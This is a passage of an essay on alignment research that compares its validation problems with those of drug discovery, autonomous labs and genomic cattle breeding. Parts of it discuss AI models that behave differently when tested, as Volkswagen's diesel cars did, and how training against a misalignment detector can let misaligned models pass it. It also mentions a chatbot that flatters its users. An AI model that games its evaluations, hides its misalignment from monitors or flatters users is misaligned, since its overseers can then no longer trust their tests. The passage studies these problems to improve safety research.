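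Researchers can read and change any part of a model, which is an advantage. But Ratti and Zuchowski, following the philosopher Alex John London, point out that drugs and machine learning are both opaque, and that people often know something works without having a theory of why. This is acceptable in medicine because trials show whether a drug helps. Jack Scannell told Lubroth that the accepted explanation of how lithium works had changed during his career, which "does not stop lithium working". Alignment researchers have no such final trial, so they need to understand the mechanism more than drug researchers do.

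Two of the four proposed causes of Eroom's law, competition from cheap older drugs and tighter regulation, have no close equivalent in alignment. A developer can usually add a new alignment method to an old one, whereas a new drug has to improve on existing generics. The hundredfold fall in new drugs per dollar is therefore a poor guide to how productive alignment research will be.

Drug development is also slow partly because it includes useful work on safety and quality. The physician's comparison estimates that this work takes 50–90% of drug development spending, compared with a low single-digit percentage at AI companies. These figures are rough, and the first includes the cost of failed candidates. Still, an alignment programme that skipped most of its checking would look faster only because the comparison ignored the skipped work. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration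 through general-purpose AI?* (2025) similarly argues that the speed-up from designing drugs and proteins with AI can only be judged once the effort of validating them is included.

### What is harder with models

Most drug candidates that do well in cells and animals still fail in people. Cold Takes therefore overstates medicine's advantage over AI safety when it describes each stage of drug testing, from test tubes to animals to people, as reasonably predictive of the next. Medicine's real advantage is that a trial can reveal the failure while only a few people are taking the drug.

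A model may also behave differently during a test. Cold Takes compares this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which the company programmed to turn on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, they emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Regulators can measure a car's emissions on the road, but a developer can't safely test a model by giving it a real opportunity to take power.

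Training models to pass a test can make the problem worse. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* describes a list of training ideas, 90% of which produce a misaligned model, and a test that gives the right answer 90% of the time. If researchers train 100 models and then test them, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models should pass, so half of those that pass are aligned. But if researchers train every model to pass, and a small change is enough to make any failing misaligned model pass while still misaligned, then in the worst case all 100 pass and only 10 are aligned, the same share as without the test.

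Drug chemists have met a milder version of this problem. According to Scannell, chemists on early target-based projects first made compounds as potent as possible, and often ended up with compounds whose other properties were too bad to fix. In the early 1970s, James Black's team sometimes tested its stomach acid drugs in live animals, where it could measure acid, side effects and how the body handled the drug all at once. Each round was slow and covered very few compounds, but it showed the team whether improving one property had made another worse.

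Alignment researchers can do this much faster. Chen and colleagues had their agents optimise several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general abilities.

A harder problem is that the AI models being studied keep changing. Scannell and Bosley borrow the term "domain of validity" from physics, where it means the range of conditions in which a theory works. Classical mechanics correctly predicts the path of a jumping flea and the orbits of Neptune's moons, but not how electrons move around an atom. A new generation of models may fall outside the domain in which a developer checked that its tests work.

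*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares deliberately misaligned models to mice with induced diseases. The comparison is good, but mice and people have hardly changed in fifty years, so medical researchers have had time to learn which kinds of results in mice don't hold in people. Alignment researchers have to work out how a small model differs from a large one while both are changing.

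Drug discovery is beginning to have this problem too. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) describes safety models trained on the compounds chemists used to select. AI now changes which compounds chemists propose, so the same models have to be used on unfamiliar ones. Drug companies at least have an established practice of running new studies when a drug changes. In the comparison, the physician criticises AI companies for applying safety results well beyond the uses they tested.

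Finally, an error in alignment research may go unnoticed until it does serious harm. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay says that capabilities researchers can check their work against revenue and try again if they fail, while alignment researchers may have to rely on faulty human judgement and may not get another attempt. This applies to the worst failures, but not to one like a chatbot flattering its users, which people notice and the developer can fix by withdrawing the chatbot.

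### Bad interpretation and bad tests

Autonomous labs and drug screening both disappointed people who had expected speed to be enough, but they went wrong at different steps.

A-Lab's robots worked, but the results were misinterpreted. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) calls the correction to A-Lab's paper a warning that people still have to audit what counts as success in an experiment, which substances were identified, and whether they are new. Much of the remedy was better analysis of the same X-ray data.

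Drug screening results could be correct and still reveal little about the disease. Better analysis of the same data would not have helped, so researchers needed a better test.

Neither case shows a shortage of experiments. A-Lab's critics wanted to know what its 353 recipes had produced, not to see more recipes, and one company's failed search for antibiotics tested up to 500,000 compounds at a time. These cases therefore don't directly support the view that compute for experiments will limit alignment research.

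An alignment study can report a lucky score or use a benchmark that barely tracks how the model behaves in use. Repeating the training run will expose the first problem but won't fix the second. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* describes automation as easier to defend in machine learning than in most sciences, because experiments are cheap and feedback is fast. Both are mainly reasons to worry less about lucky scores.

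### How much should two disappointments count?

A-Lab and drug screening are prominent examples of fast research that disappointed. They were chosen partly for that reason, so they are weak evidence of how often fast research disappoints.

Suppose 20 fields have become much faster at running experiments, and a forecaster is undecided between two views. On the first view, each field has a 30% chance of disappointing, and on the second, a 70% chance. If the forecaster picks two fields at random and both disappoint, the forecaster's confidence in the second view should rise from 50% to about 84%. But if somebody searches all 20 fields for two disappointments, they will almost certainly find them on either view, so the forecaster's confidence should stay at about 50%.

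The actual choice of cases was probably somewhere in between. The drug industry is large and has kept records for decades, so it would be a natural case to study regardless of what had happened there. A-Lab is a much weaker choice because it is a single lab that became famous partly through the dispute.

The cases are more useful for explaining how speed can fail to help. The calculation that a weak test wastes a large search depends on its assumptions about candidates and tests, not on facts about drugs. A forecaster can use it without believing that most fields resemble drug discovery, but still has to find out how weak alignment's tests are, which can't be learned from the history of drugs.

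### A field where faster testing paid

Mathematics is one counterexample. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* says proof checkers such as Lean removed a critical bottleneck, and expects other fields to speed up to the extent that they can make validation cheaper. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026) proposes bringing machine checking to other sciences. In its examples, software checks everything except a researcher's answers about how to model the problem, which could still be wrong.

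Dairy breeding is a closer match, because its quick test is imperfect. Breeders want bulls whose daughters will be good dairy cows. Bulls give no milk themselves, so breeders used to mate each young bull with a sample of cows, raise the daughters and measure their performance before using the best bulls widely. In *A Comparison of the Adoption of Genomic Selection Across Different Breeding Institutions*, Gholami, Wimmer and colleagues (2021) explain that this wait pushed the generation interval, the average age of parents when their offspring are born, above five years.

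Since about 2009, breeders have been able to estimate a young bull's value from tens of thousands of markers in its DNA. The estimate is less accurate than waiting for the daughters, but it is available years earlier. A standard formula, the breeder's equation, gives the trade-off:

genetic gain per year = selection intensity × accuracy × genetic spread / generation interval

Selection intensity is how far above average the chosen animals score. Accuracy, the test's predictive validity, is the correlation between the estimate and the animal's true breeding value. Suppose, with invented accuracies, that the old test has an accuracy of 0.9 and a generation takes six years, while the DNA test has an accuracy of 0.7 and a generation takes three. If nothing else changes, progress is 56% faster with the DNA test. If the DNA test's accuracy were only 0.4, progress would be 11% slower than with the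 old test.

The real results were good. Wiggans and Carrillo (2022), in *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle*, report that the net merit of marketed Holstein bulls, an index of their economic value, rose by $85 a year after the change, compared with $40 a year from 2005 to 2009. Gains were already accelerating before the change, since $40 was about three times the $13 a year of 2000 to 2004, so the DNA test may not account for all of the increase.

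But other countries saw similar improvements. *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain* (Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues, 2019) found that annual genetic gain rose by 33% to 71% in three French breeds, while generation intervals fell by a factor of 1.7 to 2. Gholami and colleagues report that progress in German Holsteins more than doubled.

To achieve this, breeders needed both cheap DNA chips and decades of records on bulls whose daughters they had already measured. They used the records to estimate the effect of each marker. Four European breeding organisations each contributed records on about 4,000 bulls to a shared pool. Wiggans and Carrillo explain that the test loses accuracy as the reshuffling of DNA between generations gradually separates markers from the genes they stand for, so breeders have to keep measuring cows and re-estimating the effects.

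Even with a valid test, breeders improve only the traits they choose to measure. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* reports that annual milk yield rose by 79% between 1964 and 2004, before the DNA test, while the time cows took to conceive grew by about 30 days. Neither trait changed in a Minnesota herd that researchers had kept without selection since 1964. Faster generations can also increase inbreeding. *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection* found that a measure of inbreeding in North American Holsteins rose from 0.12 in 2011 to 0.15 in 2016.

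The benefits are harder to show in crops. In one maize experiment that Gholami and colleagues describe, DNA-based selection worked better than ordinary field selection when water was short but worse when water was plentiful.

Dairy breeding is also an example chosen because it went well, so we can't infer from it how often faster testing helps. Its quick, imperfect test was worth using because breeders could compare the predictions with the milk records of thousands of bulls' daughters, and new records kept arriving. Alignment researchers have quick benchmarks for many common failures, but they would need to follow large numbers of repaired models in use to build up comparable records.
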